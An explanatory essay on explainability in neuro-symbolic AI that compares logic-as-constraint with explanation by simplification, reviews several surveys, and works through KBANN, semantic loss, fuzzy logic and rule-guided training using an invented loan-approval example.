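# Logic as constraint and explanation by simplification: the two main kinds of explanation in neuro-symbolic AI

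## What has to be explained in a system that mixes neural networks and logic?

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit symbols and rules, which people can write down and read. Research on such systems goes back to the 1990s, and their supporters often call them explainable because they contain logic. *On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI* (Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini, 2020) surveys the field ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence). The explanations it covers are mainly of two kinds, logic as constraint, where rules restrict what a network learns or outputs, and explanation by simplification, where a simpler logical model imitates a trained network. To judge either kind, one has to know what needs explaining, and most of that is in the neural network.

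### Neural networks

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Its smallest part is the neuron, for which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the formula

$$\nu(x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b).$$

The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a number $b$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ (the activation function) to the sum. In the oldest version, $\sigma$ is a threshold, so the neuron outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

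An invented bank records three facts about each loan applicant, using 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income, high debt, and past default (failure to repay an earlier loan). A threshold neuron with weights 1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 gives an applicant with steady income, high debt and no default a sum of 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so it outputs 1. If the applicant also has a default, the sum drops to −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. In a case this small, anyone can read the reasons off the weights. Steady income counts for the applicant, debt and default count against, and all three count equally.

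This stops working when the network has more layers. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so a weight in the second layer multiplies a quantity that no one defined or named.

An algorithm called gradient descent, not a person, sets the weights. The developer collects examples of inputs with the desired outputs and picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. Suppose the bank trains on its old files, with 1 for a granted loan and 0 for a refusal, and uses the squared difference as the loss. If its loan officers granted 55 out of every 100 applications of a certain type, the average loss for that type at output $p$ is $0.55(1-p)^2+0.45p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0.55$. If the network is flexible enough to treat that type separately, its output for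 the type will move towards 0.55, but the loss contains no information about why the officers granted some applications and refused others.

Petersen and Zech remark that a deep network often remains a black box even to someone who knows all its weights and biases, because it repeatedly combines linear and non-linear steps. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives three reasons for the difficulty. First, what the network has learned is spread over many parameters. Second, its layers compound one another, so small changes interact in complicated ways. Third, a large network can rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned, and an explanation may then look plausible but misstate the cause.

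Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe every number in a network exactly and alter any of them at will, yet still do not understand it, which is odd by the standards of other sciences. The weights are also not unique to the function a network computes. Doubling every weight and the bias in the neuron above changes none of its outputs, and Petersen and Zech note that quite different architectures and weights typically yield the same function.

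### Rules and symbols

The basic unit on the logical side is the proposition, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this applicant has defaulted before". Connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if … then") build longer statements out of short ones. The bank's rule that past default implies no approval is one such statement.

"Implies" has a weaker meaning here than in conversation. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* explains. The rule therefore fails only for an applicant who has defaulted and gets the loan. For anyone without a default, it holds whatever the bank does. It is equivalent to "no past default, or no approval", and it can be true without any connection between the two parts. If a network refuses a defaulter purely because of high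 debt, the rule holds even though the default had nothing to do with the refusal. This is easy to forget when someone offers a satisfied rule as the reason for a decision.

A predicate is a property or relation that can be true of different things, such as *defaulted(x)* or *approved(x)*. With predicates, the bank can state its rule once for all applicants: for every *x*, if *defaulted(x)* then not *approved(x)*. Propositional logic would need a separate statement for each person. Rules can also use numbers, since a comparison such as "income above 30,000" is either true or false.

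The network's inputs are also symbols of a kind, so "symbolic" needs a stricter definition. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) takes three conditions from earlier work: a set of symbols, a grammar that lets people combine them in possibly infinite ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. Arrays of numbers typically fail the second condition because their size is fixed. The bank can add "unless a guarantor signs" to its rule, but a network with three inputs has nowhere to put a guarantor. The layers between input and output usually fail the third condition as well, because one number there means almost nothing without its neighbours. Systems that store what they have learned in such arrays are called sub-symbolic.

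A symbolic rule can still be hard to read, for example if it has forty conditions. Stan and colleagues stress that expressing a rule in logic does not guarantee that people will understand it, and that their understanding depends on the rule's length, its logical form and how well its terms are named.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers admit that they use "interpretability", "explainability" and "explanation" inconsistently. For Calegari and colleagues, interpretability concerns the effort a person needs to attach meaning to how a system works or to its results, while explanation is the activity of making an object clear to an observer. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model. The interview study *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language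 Processing* (2025) found nearly the opposite among practitioners. Ten of its 15 interviewees associated explainability with a model's outputs, regardless of its inner workings, and ten associated interpretability with the inner workings.

The usage of Calegari and colleagues suits neuro-symbolic systems best, because under it a system can become easier to interpret without anyone explaining anything. Ciatto and colleagues describe developers altering an opaque network so that it behaves consistently with given rules. The result is more interpretable, but "no explanation is involved". *GFGE* (2026), which defines five separate capacities under these headings, adds that even an intrinsically interpretable model needs someone to communicate the relevant result. It also states that none of the five capacities guarantees fidelity (agreement between an explanation and the model), causal validity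 or any benefit to the user.

Three further distinctions matter more than the terms themselves. One is whether a system is built to be explainable or explained after training. A system is explainable by design if its makers built it so that people can read all or part of its workings. MYCIN, an early rule-based medical program, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Calegari and colleagues class logic as constraint as explainable by design and simplification as post hoc. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) raises the standard concern that post hoc explanations may not match the actual reasons for a prediction.

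Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local one deals with a single case. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) illustrates the local kind with a person who wants to know why the lender rejected their loan application. A global explanation such as "the model favours steady income" may be true of applicants in general but useless to someone who was refused despite having a steady income.

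The last distinction matters most for claims about neuro-symbolic systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism. Their test for the second property compares the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each layer with those the network computes. This presupposes that the network has an orderly mechanism. They argue that it often does, but concede that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or used a set of faulty heuristics.

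### The loan network

Suppose the bank now has a trained network with several layers. The network takes the three yes/no inputs in order (steady income, high debt, past default) and outputs a probability of approval. The bank grants the loan when that probability is above 0.5.

| Input | Steady income | High debt | Past default | Probability of approval | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
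| 100 | yes | no | no | 0.95 | 50% | approve |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 0.70 | 20% | approve |
| 000 | no | no | no | 0.60 | 3% | approve |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0.20 | 12% | refuse |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 0.55 | 2% | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 0.30 | 4% | refuse |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0.15 | 4% | refuse |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0.05 | 5% | refuse |

Three quarters of applicants get a loan. The network breaks the bank's rule in one row, 101, where it approves an applicant with a past default with an output of 0.55. That row holds 2% of all applicants, but only 15% of applicants have a past default, so the network approves about one defaulter in seven or eight.

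An auditor could ask whether this network obeys the rule. Answering requires only the network's outputs, and trying all eight input combinations shows that it breaks the rule on 101. With thirty yes/no inputs instead of three, there would be more than a billion combinations, and trying them all would soon become impractical.

She could also ask what policy the network follows. Three yes/no inputs allow $2^{2^3}=256$ different policies, by the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023), and the decision column is one of them. *Propositional Logic* also shows how to turn any such column into a logical formula by describing each approved row with "and" and "not", then joining the descriptions with "or". The formula is exact, but it only restates the table in another notation, and a useful answer would be shorter.

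An applicant may also want to know why the bank refused them. Someone in row 111 has a steady income, high debt and a past default, and the bank refuses them at 0.30. The network approves row 101, which has the same default but no high debt, so the default alone did not cause the refusal, although a clerk with the rule book would point to it. The network also approves row 110, which has the high debt but no default. Removing either the debt or the default reverses the decision, and it is not obvious which of them should be called the reason.

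The last thing to explain is whether the network's internal steps match the reasons given for its decisions. The decision column can't settle this, because the single threshold neuron from earlier, with weights 1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, makes the same eight decisions as the bank's network but works differently. If the bank's network were one neuron with an S-shaped (logistic) activation, high debt would lower the log-odds of approval, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount for everybody. In the table, it lowers them by 2.1 for applicants with steady income and no default (0.95 to 0.70) but by only 1.0 for those with steady income and a default (0.55 to 0.30). An auditor who sees the probabilities can therefore rule out the single neuron. But many larger networks would fit all eight probabilities exactly, and she has to look inside the network to tell them apart.

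## Where does the division into two kinds of explanation come from?

Calegari and colleagues started with eight kinds of explanation, taken from general surveys of explainable AI, and found that almost all the methods they were reviewing fell under two of them.

Two of the eight count as explainable by design. In "transparent box design", people can read the model as it stands. In "logics as constraint", readable rules restrict what a model does, though the model may still contain a black box. The other six are post hoc. Five of them explain a model through text, pictures, examples, scores for each input's importance, or separate treatment of smaller regions of the problem. In the sixth, "model simplification", also called explanation by simplification, the developer builds a completely new system that is simpler than the old one but behaves as similarly as possible.

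They also sort methods by architecture into "integration", where logic and network blend into one model, and "composition", where the two stay separate blocks. Composition covers methods that extract rules or trees from a trained model and methods that inject a knowledge graph (a collection of facts linking named things) into a network.

Their main table has 29 rows. Grouped by architecture and purpose, they look like this:

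| Methods | Number | Architecture | Kind of explanation | Goals they credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks built from rules or trained under them, such as KBANN and Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | integration | logics as constraint | trustworthiness, confidence, fairness; transferability for four of the five |
| Networks that work with logic programs or learn new rules, such as DeepProbLog | 5 | integration | logics as constraint | transferability, informativeness, fairness, accessibility |
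| Markov logic networks | 1 | integration | transparent box | causality, informativeness, interactivity |
| Knowledge-graph injection | 5 | composition | logics as constraint | trustworthiness, informativeness, confidence, fairness |
| Rule and tree extraction | 13 | composition | simplification | trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, possibly fairness |

Markov logic networks are the one exception. They attach a weight to each logical formula and calculate probabilities from the weighted formulas. They fall under neither of the two main headings because they contain no black box to explain.

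You can predict a method's kind of explanation from whether it puts logic into a model or extracts it from a trained one, except in the case of Markov logic networks. This is less surprising than it first looks. Calegari and colleagues included only methods that combine symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques, so the columns for heat maps and importance scores could not include examples that use no logic. And a method that turns a network into a shorter set of rules is a model simplification more or less by definition. Calegari and colleagues treat the empty columns as unexplored research directions, and add that text and pictures are easy to produce once a tree has been extracted.

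The methods under the two headings also come mostly from different periods. Eleven of the 13 extraction methods date from 1988 to 2008, while 14 of the 15 constraint methods date from 2014 to 2019.

### What the two kinds are supposed to achieve

The goals in the last column come from a list of nine in an earlier survey. Trustworthiness is confidence that a model will act as expected, and informativeness is the model's ability to provide information about the problem. Transferability is harder to define, but it covers being able to understand a model, reimplement it and recover the constraints on it.

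The main argument for constraint methods is that rules lower the risk of a network learning unwanted behaviour from its data. Developers can also write rules against a bias if logic can express it. The argument for extraction is that rules make the network's function explicit. A reader can see which rule led to which decision, spot biases the network has learned, and move the rules into another system.

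These arguments concern what the methods ought to achieve, and Calegari and colleagues offer few measurements to support them. Their table of goals uses brackets to mark those that their own analysis found but the original papers never mention. About half of the relevant papers mention trust and almost none mention fairness, so most of the table's entries for fairness come from the survey's own analysis. They also concede that there are no agreed metrics for how much interpretability such methods add.

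Some of the credited benefits are overstated. Calegari and colleagues write that systems trained under rules will "behave as expected in all possible scenarios", but just before that they make a much weaker claim, that a penalty for breaking the rules makes training *more likely* to find weights consistent with them. Suppose the loan bank adds such a penalty and the output for row 101 (steady income, no high debt, past default) falls from 0.55 to 0.52. The output has moved in the right direction, but the bank still lends to every applicant in that row.

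It is also doubtful that extraction deserves credit for causality. They define causality as the discovery of causal relationships among the variables in the data, and acknowledge that a sub-symbolic model finds only correlations. A tree that imitates the model will contain the same correlations. It might suggest a causal hypothesis to test, which is the weaker claim they make elsewhere.

They contradict themselves on transferability. They credit all five methods in the table's second row with it, but later write that methods based on rule learning generally do not address it, because these methods find new rules without representing the system's knowledge as a whole.

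They recommend post hoc methods for keeping a high-performing black box, and explainable-by-design methods for critical settings where interpretability matters more than accuracy. This advice is sensible for transparent boxes but fits logic as constraint much less well, because a network trained under rules is still a network, and its users may understand it no better than before. They also report that rules sometimes improve performance, so training under rules may not sacrifice accuracy either.

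### Two headings for two different questions

A more serious problem is that the headings don't exclude each other. "Logics as constraint" describes when logic enters and what it does to the model, while "simplification" describes what the reader receives at the end. A method can do both, as CILP++, one of the 29, plainly does. It shapes a network according to background rules, trains it on examples, and then extracts a new rule from the trained network. Calegari and colleagues file it under constraint but acknowledge that its last step resembles simplification.

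Separating the two questions gives a table with four cells. The table below lists each method under its own name and places it according to how it is described as working.

| | The reader gets rules learned from data, or a proof | The reader gets only the rules that people put in |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic enters before or during training** | CILP++, Neural Theorem Prover, ∂ILP, DeepProbLog, Lifted Relational Neural Networks, Markov logic networks; KBANN followed by MofN | KBANN alone, deep networks with logic rules, Logic Tensor Networks, Semantic Loss, Lyrics, the five knowledge-graph methods |
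| **Logic enters only after training** | The other 12 extraction methods, such as TREPAN | None of the 29 |

KBANN appears twice because of MofN, a method that extracts rules from trained KBANN networks. KBANN turns a set of rules into the structure and starting weights of a network, and training then adjusts the weights. Calegari and colleagues put KBANN under constraint and MofN under simplification, although MofN works only on networks built by KBANN.

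Some placements are debatable, such as that of Logic Tensor Networks. This method trains a network to make given formulas as true as possible, but it also lets a user query the network for the truth of new statements. Calegari and colleagues describe this as a step towards a system that explains itself. If such answers count as a readable account of what the network learned, the method belongs one cell to the left.

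Even so, the top row shows that the heading "logics as constraint" combines five methods that can give people new rules to read with ten that mostly cannot. Someone who hears that a system is "explainable by design" because it uses logic cannot tell which kind it is.

The bank could fill the empty cell by leaving its network alone and adding a filter that refuses everyone with a past default. Only row 101 would change, and the share of applicants who get a loan would fall from 75% to 73%. The bank's rule would always hold, but nobody would learn any more about how the network reaches its other decisions. Few people would call the filter an explanation of the network, which raises the question of why a rule should count as an explanation when the developer applies it earlier.

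### Does obeying a rule explain anything?

The 2020 survey defines explanation as an activity directed at an observer. A network can obey a rule without anyone observing it, so obeying the rule is not in itself an explanation under this definition. At most, telling someone that the network obeys the rule could be one.

The bank's rule fixes four of the eight rows as refusals and leaves the other four open, so $2^4=16$ of the 256 possible policies obey it. One of them approves everyone without a past default, and another refuses every applicant. An auditor who knows only that the network obeys the rule cannot tell these two policies apart, so she does not know how it treats the 85% of applicants who have never defaulted.

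Still, she has learned something relevant. If she only wants to know whether the bank lends to defaulters, she has a complete answer. If the rule holds without exception, an applicant with a past default can also learn from it that the default was enough to guarantee refusal, whatever else was on the form. That is a reason of a sort, even though the network's calculation need not have depended on the default. The rule explains nothing for an applicant in row 010, who has high debt and no default.

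So a network's following rules can support an explanation for some observers and some questions, but the label "explainable by design" suggests a good deal more. Calegari and colleagues' second definition, which counts a system as explainable as long as someone can explain "any of its opaque components", doesn't help. If "any" means "every", a network trained under rules fails, because no one has explained its hidden layers. If it means "at least one", nearly all networks pass, constrained or not, since some of the extraction methods in the survey work on any classifier.

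The best argument for counting logic as constraint as a kind of explanation is that a system could report, for each decision, which rules applied and whether it satisfied them. Stan and colleagues describe this possibility, which would give people more than a general assurance. But they also list a limitation of methods that add penalties to the loss, which is that they certify compliance without revealing the mechanism inside. On that reading, logic as constraint gives people evidence about a network's behaviour. Calegari and colleagues consider it trustworthy on similar grounds, which don't depend on calling it an explanation.

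### Extraction and injection

Ciatto and Omicini, who wrote the 2020 survey with one other colleague, later returned to the subject with three others. Ciatto and colleagues keep the earlier definitions of interpretation and explanation almost word for word, and still treat the translation of an opaque model into a readable one as an explanation. But they change the classes to symbolic knowledge extraction, which puts into symbolic form what a model has learned from data, and symbolic knowledge injection, which makes a model follow symbolic knowledge that people supply. They found 132 methods of extraction and 117 of injection, compared with 29 methods of all kinds in 2020.

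The new names fix the mismatch between the old headings because both now describe the direction in which knowledge moves. "Injection" also becomes much broader than it was in 2020, when it covered only the five knowledge-graph methods, although Calegari and colleagues admitted that many of their integrated systems injected knowledge too.

More importantly, Ciatto and colleagues use extraction to inspect how a model behaves and injection to control that behaviour. They hold that making a network consistent with rules doesn't explain it, which in effect withdraws half of the 2020 finding. They still count extraction as a kind of explanation, but they treat injection as a way of making a network easier to interpret.

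Systems like DeepProbLog fit this scheme badly. In DeepProbLog, a neural network estimates the probabilities of certain facts, and a logic program calculates the answer from them. People put the logic in, but the system still uses it every time it makes a prediction.

### A third class

Stan and colleagues put hybrid systems in a separate class from extraction and injection. In their scheme, extraction must leave the trained network unchanged and return a symbolic model with a readable meaning, whose predictions approximate the network's on a stated distribution of inputs. Injection works during training, through a penalty in the loss, a restriction on the architecture, or a symbolic teacher that the network learns to follow. In a hybrid system, symbolic reasoning is a step in computing the prediction, so the system can record that step as it runs.

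Stan and colleagues review 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, and class 79 as extraction, 71 as injection and 123 as hybrid. The number of extraction studies held steady, with 37 in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. Between the same periods, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69. Stan and colleagues see a shift from explaining black boxes to building systems that are explainable by design.

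The trend may well be real, but the shares (29%, 26% and 45%) are a poor guide to the whole field. A computer program first cut 3,749 reports to 535, scoring papers within each topic 55% on how much they differed from their neighbours and 45% on how typical they were. Reading the full texts left 262 studies, and experts added 11 during peer review. Because the selection favoured unusual papers, the sample is good for mapping the variety of the literature but much less good for measuring how common each type is.

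The borders are also less firm than the counts suggest. Stan and colleagues report that they had at first listed a paper on counterfactual explanations (which describe how a changed input would change the output) under injection by mistake. They handle one whole family of designs inconsistently, as their comparison with an older scheme shows. That scheme comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who distinguished six neuro-symbolic architectures by where the symbols sit and which part calls the other. In their account, the six correspond to their own classes as follows:

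| How the parts fit together | Example | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out, with a neural network in between | language models | none |
| A symbolic solver calls a network as a subroutine | game-playing programs that search ahead and use a network to judge positions | hybrid |
| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner works on them | programs that reason about objects recognised in an image | hybrid |
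| Rules or solvers supply the data or labels that train a network | networks that learn from a solver's answers | injection |
| The developer compiles rules into the structure of a network | layers that compute logical formulas | injection |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner on demand | agents that call a planner | hybrid |

They classify the fifth architecture inconsistently, putting it under injection in their comparison but elsewhere listing the same design as a recurring type of hybrid. Both choices are defensible, since the rules enter before training and then take part in every prediction. Logic Tensor Networks and related methods are close to the boundary between injection and hybrids, so the split between 71 and 123 depends partly on convention.

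None of the six architectures has extraction as its closest match, which makes sense because Kautz was sorting systems, and extraction is something people do to a system after building it. An auditor can extract a tree from a plain network, from a network trained under rules, or from the neural part of a hybrid. Simplification, the old heading, can also be applied to any of these systems after they are built, which is the main reason that choosing between constraint and simplification was never a choice between two types of system.

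### Degrees instead of kinds

The schemes so far sort methods by kind but don't rate how explainable each method is. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take the distinction between explainability by design and post hoc explanation from the 2020 survey. But they also grade 191 studies on whether people can read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts, and whether they can follow how the system reaches its decision.

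| Grade | What passes between the parts | How the system decides | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unreadable | unreadable | 74 |
| Medium-low | partly readable | partly readable | 110 |
| Medium | fully readable on at least one of the two criteria | | 3 |
| Medium-high | readable | readable | 1 |
| High | no translation needed, as both parts use one representation | readable | 3 |

That puts 184 of the 191 studies, or 96%, in the two lowest grades. All three studies with the top grade use logical neural networks, in which each neuron stands for a piece of a logical formula and carries a lower and an upper bound on how true that piece is. Zhang and Sheng also name five papers, four of which propose loss functions for neuro-symbolic learning and one a regularisation method (an extra term or restriction that steers training). They judge that none of the five made its model more interpretable.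 In the 2020 survey, a rule-based penalty in the loss was a standard example of explainability by design.

The 96% does not prove that neuro-symbolic systems are opaque, because it is based on Zhang and Sheng's own judgement of how readable the parts of a system are. They did not test whether readers understood the systems, or whether the readable parts gave a true account of the rest.

Some of the grades are also harsh. Zhang and Sheng place one study, on deep symbolic regression, in the medium-low group because it uses an opaque neural network to search for a mathematical formula that fits a set of data. But anyone with the mathematics can read the resulting formula and apply it without the network. A user who only wants to know how the formula makes its predictions doesn't need to understand the search, and the result comes close to what Calegari and colleagues meant by a transparent box.

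The grades are even less informative about simplification, because Zhang and Sheng searched for variants of the term "neuro-symbolic" and covered roughly the decade to early 2024. Most of the extraction methods in the 2020 survey predate that period.

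## How is a logical rule built into a neural network?

The loan network approves row 101 (steady income, no high debt, past default), although the bank's rule forbids loans to anyone with a past default. The bank's developers can add the rule at four points: the network's starting structure, its loss function, the answers it learns from, or the moment it produces an output. Only the last of these guarantees that the output follows the rule.

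### Rules as a starting structure

KBANN builds a network from rules and then trains it on examples. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, match each part of a rule set to a part of a network. Facts become input units, final conclusions become output units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units (those between input and output), and dependencies become weighted connections. The rules must be propositional, and no conclusion may depend on itself, either directly or through other rules.

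The bank's rule alone would produce a network without hidden units, because it has no intermediate conclusion. Such a network could learn little more than a single neuron can. So suppose the bank adds a second rule, under which it refuses anyone with high debt and no steady income. The translation then works as follows.

1. Both rules end in refusal, so KBANN gives the longer one an intermediate conclusion of its own, say "overstretched". An applicant with high debt and no steady income is overstretched, and the bank refuses anyone who is overstretched or has a past default.
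2. "Overstretched" becomes a hidden unit and "refuse" the output unit, with weights that make them behave like the rules. For example, "overstretched" could have a weight of 4 from high debt, −4 from steady income and a bias of −2. Its sum is then 2 for someone with high debt and no steady income, and −2 or less for everyone else. "Refuse" could have a weight of 4 from past default, 4 from "overstretched" and a bias of −2.
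3. KBANN adds whatever the rules may have missed: extra hidden units if the user asks for them, inputs that an expert considers relevant, and links of weight zero between neighbouring levels. Here it would link past default to "overstretched".
4. It adds a small random number to every weight and bias. These are too small to affect the network's decisions, but they prevent problems that symmetry between units can cause in training.

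Before training, the network's decisions match those of the rules. With the weights above and logistic activations, its output for refusal in row 101 is about 0.88.

Training can undo this. If the bank's files show that it granted 55 out of every 100 applications in row 101, gradient descent will push the output for refusal down towards 0.45. Towell and Shavlik intend this, because they assume that the rules are only approximately correct and that the examples will improve them. KBANN is a case of logic as constraint, but its rules are even weaker than a soft constraint, since training doesn't penalise the network for departing from them.

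One of KBANN's early tests was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, among 106 sequences, 53 of which were promoters. The biologists' rules were too strict to match any of the promoters, and therefore classified exactly half of the sequences correctly. Yet Towell and Shavlik report that on this problem and another from molecular biology, networks that started from such rules classified new sequences better than systems that learned from examples alone, and better than several techniques proposed by biologists. They argue that even faulty rules point the network to the features that probably matter.

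Nobody can read the original rules in the trained network. The unit called "overstretched" now has different weights and a new link leading into it, so its name may no longer fit. In the early promoter experiments, none of the rules that researchers recovered after training included conformation, one of the conditions in the biologists' theory.

### Rules in the loss

A developer can also leave the network's structure alone and penalise it for breaking the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a penalty that works for any propositional formula. Take every possible combination of yes/no outputs, keep the combinations that satisfy the formula, add up the probabilities the network gives them, and take minus the logarithm of the total. For a formula $\alpha$ and output probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, this is

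$$L(\alpha,p)=-\ln\sum_{x\models\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i),$$

where $x\models\alpha$ means that the combination $x$ satisfies the formula. The loss is zero if all the probability is on permitted combinations, and it grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

If a loan applicant has a past default, the rule permits only refusal. In row 101 the network gives refusal a probability of 0.45, so the semantic loss is $-\ln 0.45\approx0.80$. The other three rows with a default have losses of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.05, and the average over all four is about 0.34. Rows without a default have a loss of zero because the rule allows either decision.

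The developer multiplies this penalty by a weight $w$ and adds it to the ordinary loss. Suppose the ordinary loss is the usual logarithmic one, and the bank's files contain 55% approvals for row 101. If the network can adjust that row separately, training minimises

$$-0.55\ln p-0.45\ln(1-p)-w\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=0.55/(1+w)$. The decision changes only once $w$ exceeds 0.1. With $w=1$ the output is 0.275, and no finite weight brings it to zero.

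The constraint is soft because the files push the output towards approval, the rule pushes it away, and $w$ sets the balance between them. In a real network the rows also share weights, so lowering one output changes others, and the penalty applies only to the inputs used in training.

Semantic loss depends on what a formula means, not on how it is written. Xu and colleagues prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets the conditions they set out. One condition is that a formula must never have a lower loss than a formula it implies, so equivalent formulas always have the same loss.

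However, the sum can have an enormous number of terms. Xu and colleagues reduce the work by translating the formula into a circuit, which is a network of "and" and "or" gates. The gates are arranged so that replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives the right probability. The calculation then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but some formulas produce very large circuits.

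The penalty doesn't require labels, because a developer can check whether an output is permitted without knowing which output is correct. Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They kept the labels of only 100 training images and applied the rule that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. Over ten runs, the average accuracy on test images rose from 78.46% without the rule to 98.38% with it. When all the training images had labels, the rule made almost no difference (99.34% against 99.36%).

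Most of the gain probably came from rewarding confidence rather than from logic as such. Xu and colleagues also tried a penalty that rewards confident predictions without using a logical formula. With the same 100 labels, it reached 96.27%, which accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. The "exactly one" rule also rewards confidence, because spreading probability over several digits raises the loss. But Xu and colleagues say they know of no straightforward way to extend the confidence penalty to more complex rules.

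A rule added to the loss is used only during training, so the developer can delete the formula afterwards without changing any prediction. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) count this as a disadvantage in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, because nobody can then inspect how the rule affects a particular prediction.

### When truth comes in degrees

Logic Tensor Networks also make a rule part of what training optimises, but they use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth, instead of the probability that a formula holds. A network computes a predicate such as *defaulted(x)*, and its output between 0 and 1 counts as the degree to which the statement is true. Arithmetic operations replace "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and a kind of average replaces "for every *x*".

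There are several ways to choose the arithmetic. To compare them, suppose the bank replaces its yes/no entry for past default with the output of a second network that reads scanned credit reports. For one applicant, that network outputs 0.8 for "past default", and the loan network outputs 0.55 for approval. In the table below, $d$ and $a$ stand for these two values.

| Choice of logic | Truth of "if default, then no approval" | Value here | Gain from lowering $a$ by 0.01 | Gain from lowering $d$ by 0.01 |
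|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | $1-da$ | 0.56 | 0.008 | 0.0055 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1,\,2-d-a)$ | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | $\max(1-d,\,1-a)$ | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the default is certain, all three formulas reduce to $1-a$. The choice between them matters only when the default is uncertain, because gradient descent follows the gains in the last two columns. With the maximum, training pushes only the approval down. With products, it pushes both values down, the approval somewhat more. With Łukasiewicz logic, it pushes both down equally until they add up to 1 or less. An applicant at 0.5 for default and 0.5 for approval therefore satisfies the rule completely in Łukasiewicz logic, but only to 0.75 with products.

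Lowering $d$ means becoming less sure that the applicant ever defaulted. So two of the three logics would reward the bank's system for reading the credit report less accurately. This is one way a reasoning shortcut can arise, where a system satisfies the rules but its symbols don't mean what was intended.

The value for products is also the probability that semantic loss would use if it treated the two outputs as independent. The probabilities of the permitted combinations are 0.36 for default with refusal, 0.11 for no default with approval and 0.09 for no default with refusal, which add up to 0.56. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) includes a similar calculation for a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on.

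The product version and semantic loss no longer agree when a symbol occurs more than once. If the bank enters its rule twice and joins the copies with "and", the product version gives $0.56\times0.56\approx0.31$, although the policy hasn't changed, while semantic loss still uses 0.56.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a fuzzy penalty for "exactly one digit" as a comparison. They wrote the rule in two reasonable ways. One version always had a truth value of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. A developer can therefore write a correct rule and get no effect from it. This doesn't prove that fuzzy penalties fail in general, because Xu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and picked the encodings themselves.

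Averaging over applicants can also hide violations. If defaults are known and everyone in the loan table counts equally in the average, the bank's rule is about 97% true of the loan network, even though the network approves everybody in row 101. An average that gives more weight to the worst cases would reveal more of the problem.

Fuzzy logic has the advantage that training can evaluate the formula directly, without compiling it into a circuit. The bank can keep its formulas in readable form alongside the trained network and compute how true they are for a given applicant. But the network doesn't use them to make predictions, so, as with semantic loss, deleting them after training wouldn't change any decision.

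### Learning from a teacher that follows the rule

Hu and colleagues proposed a method in 2016 that changes the answers a network learns from. At each stage of training, it constructs a teacher by taking the network's current output probabilities and shrinking those that break the rule. The network, called the student, then learns partly from the labels in the data and partly from the teacher. In its simplest form, with one rule, the teacher's probability for an output $y$ is

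$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-c\,(1-r(y))},$$

where $p(y)$ is the student's probability, $r(y)$ is 1 if $y$ obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and $c$ sets how strict the teacher is.

In row 101, the student starts at 0.55 for approval and 0.45 for refusal. With $c=1$, the teacher multiplies the probability of approval by $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, which leaves 0.20 for approval against 0.45 for refusal. Rescaled so that the two add up to 1, the teacher's probability of approval is 0.31. If the student gives equal weight to the teacher and the bank's files, its target is the midpoint of 0.31 and 0.55, which is 0.43. The teacher then recalculates from the student's new output and gets a lower probability, which lowers the student's target again. These updates repeat until the student's probability of approval settles at about 0.36.

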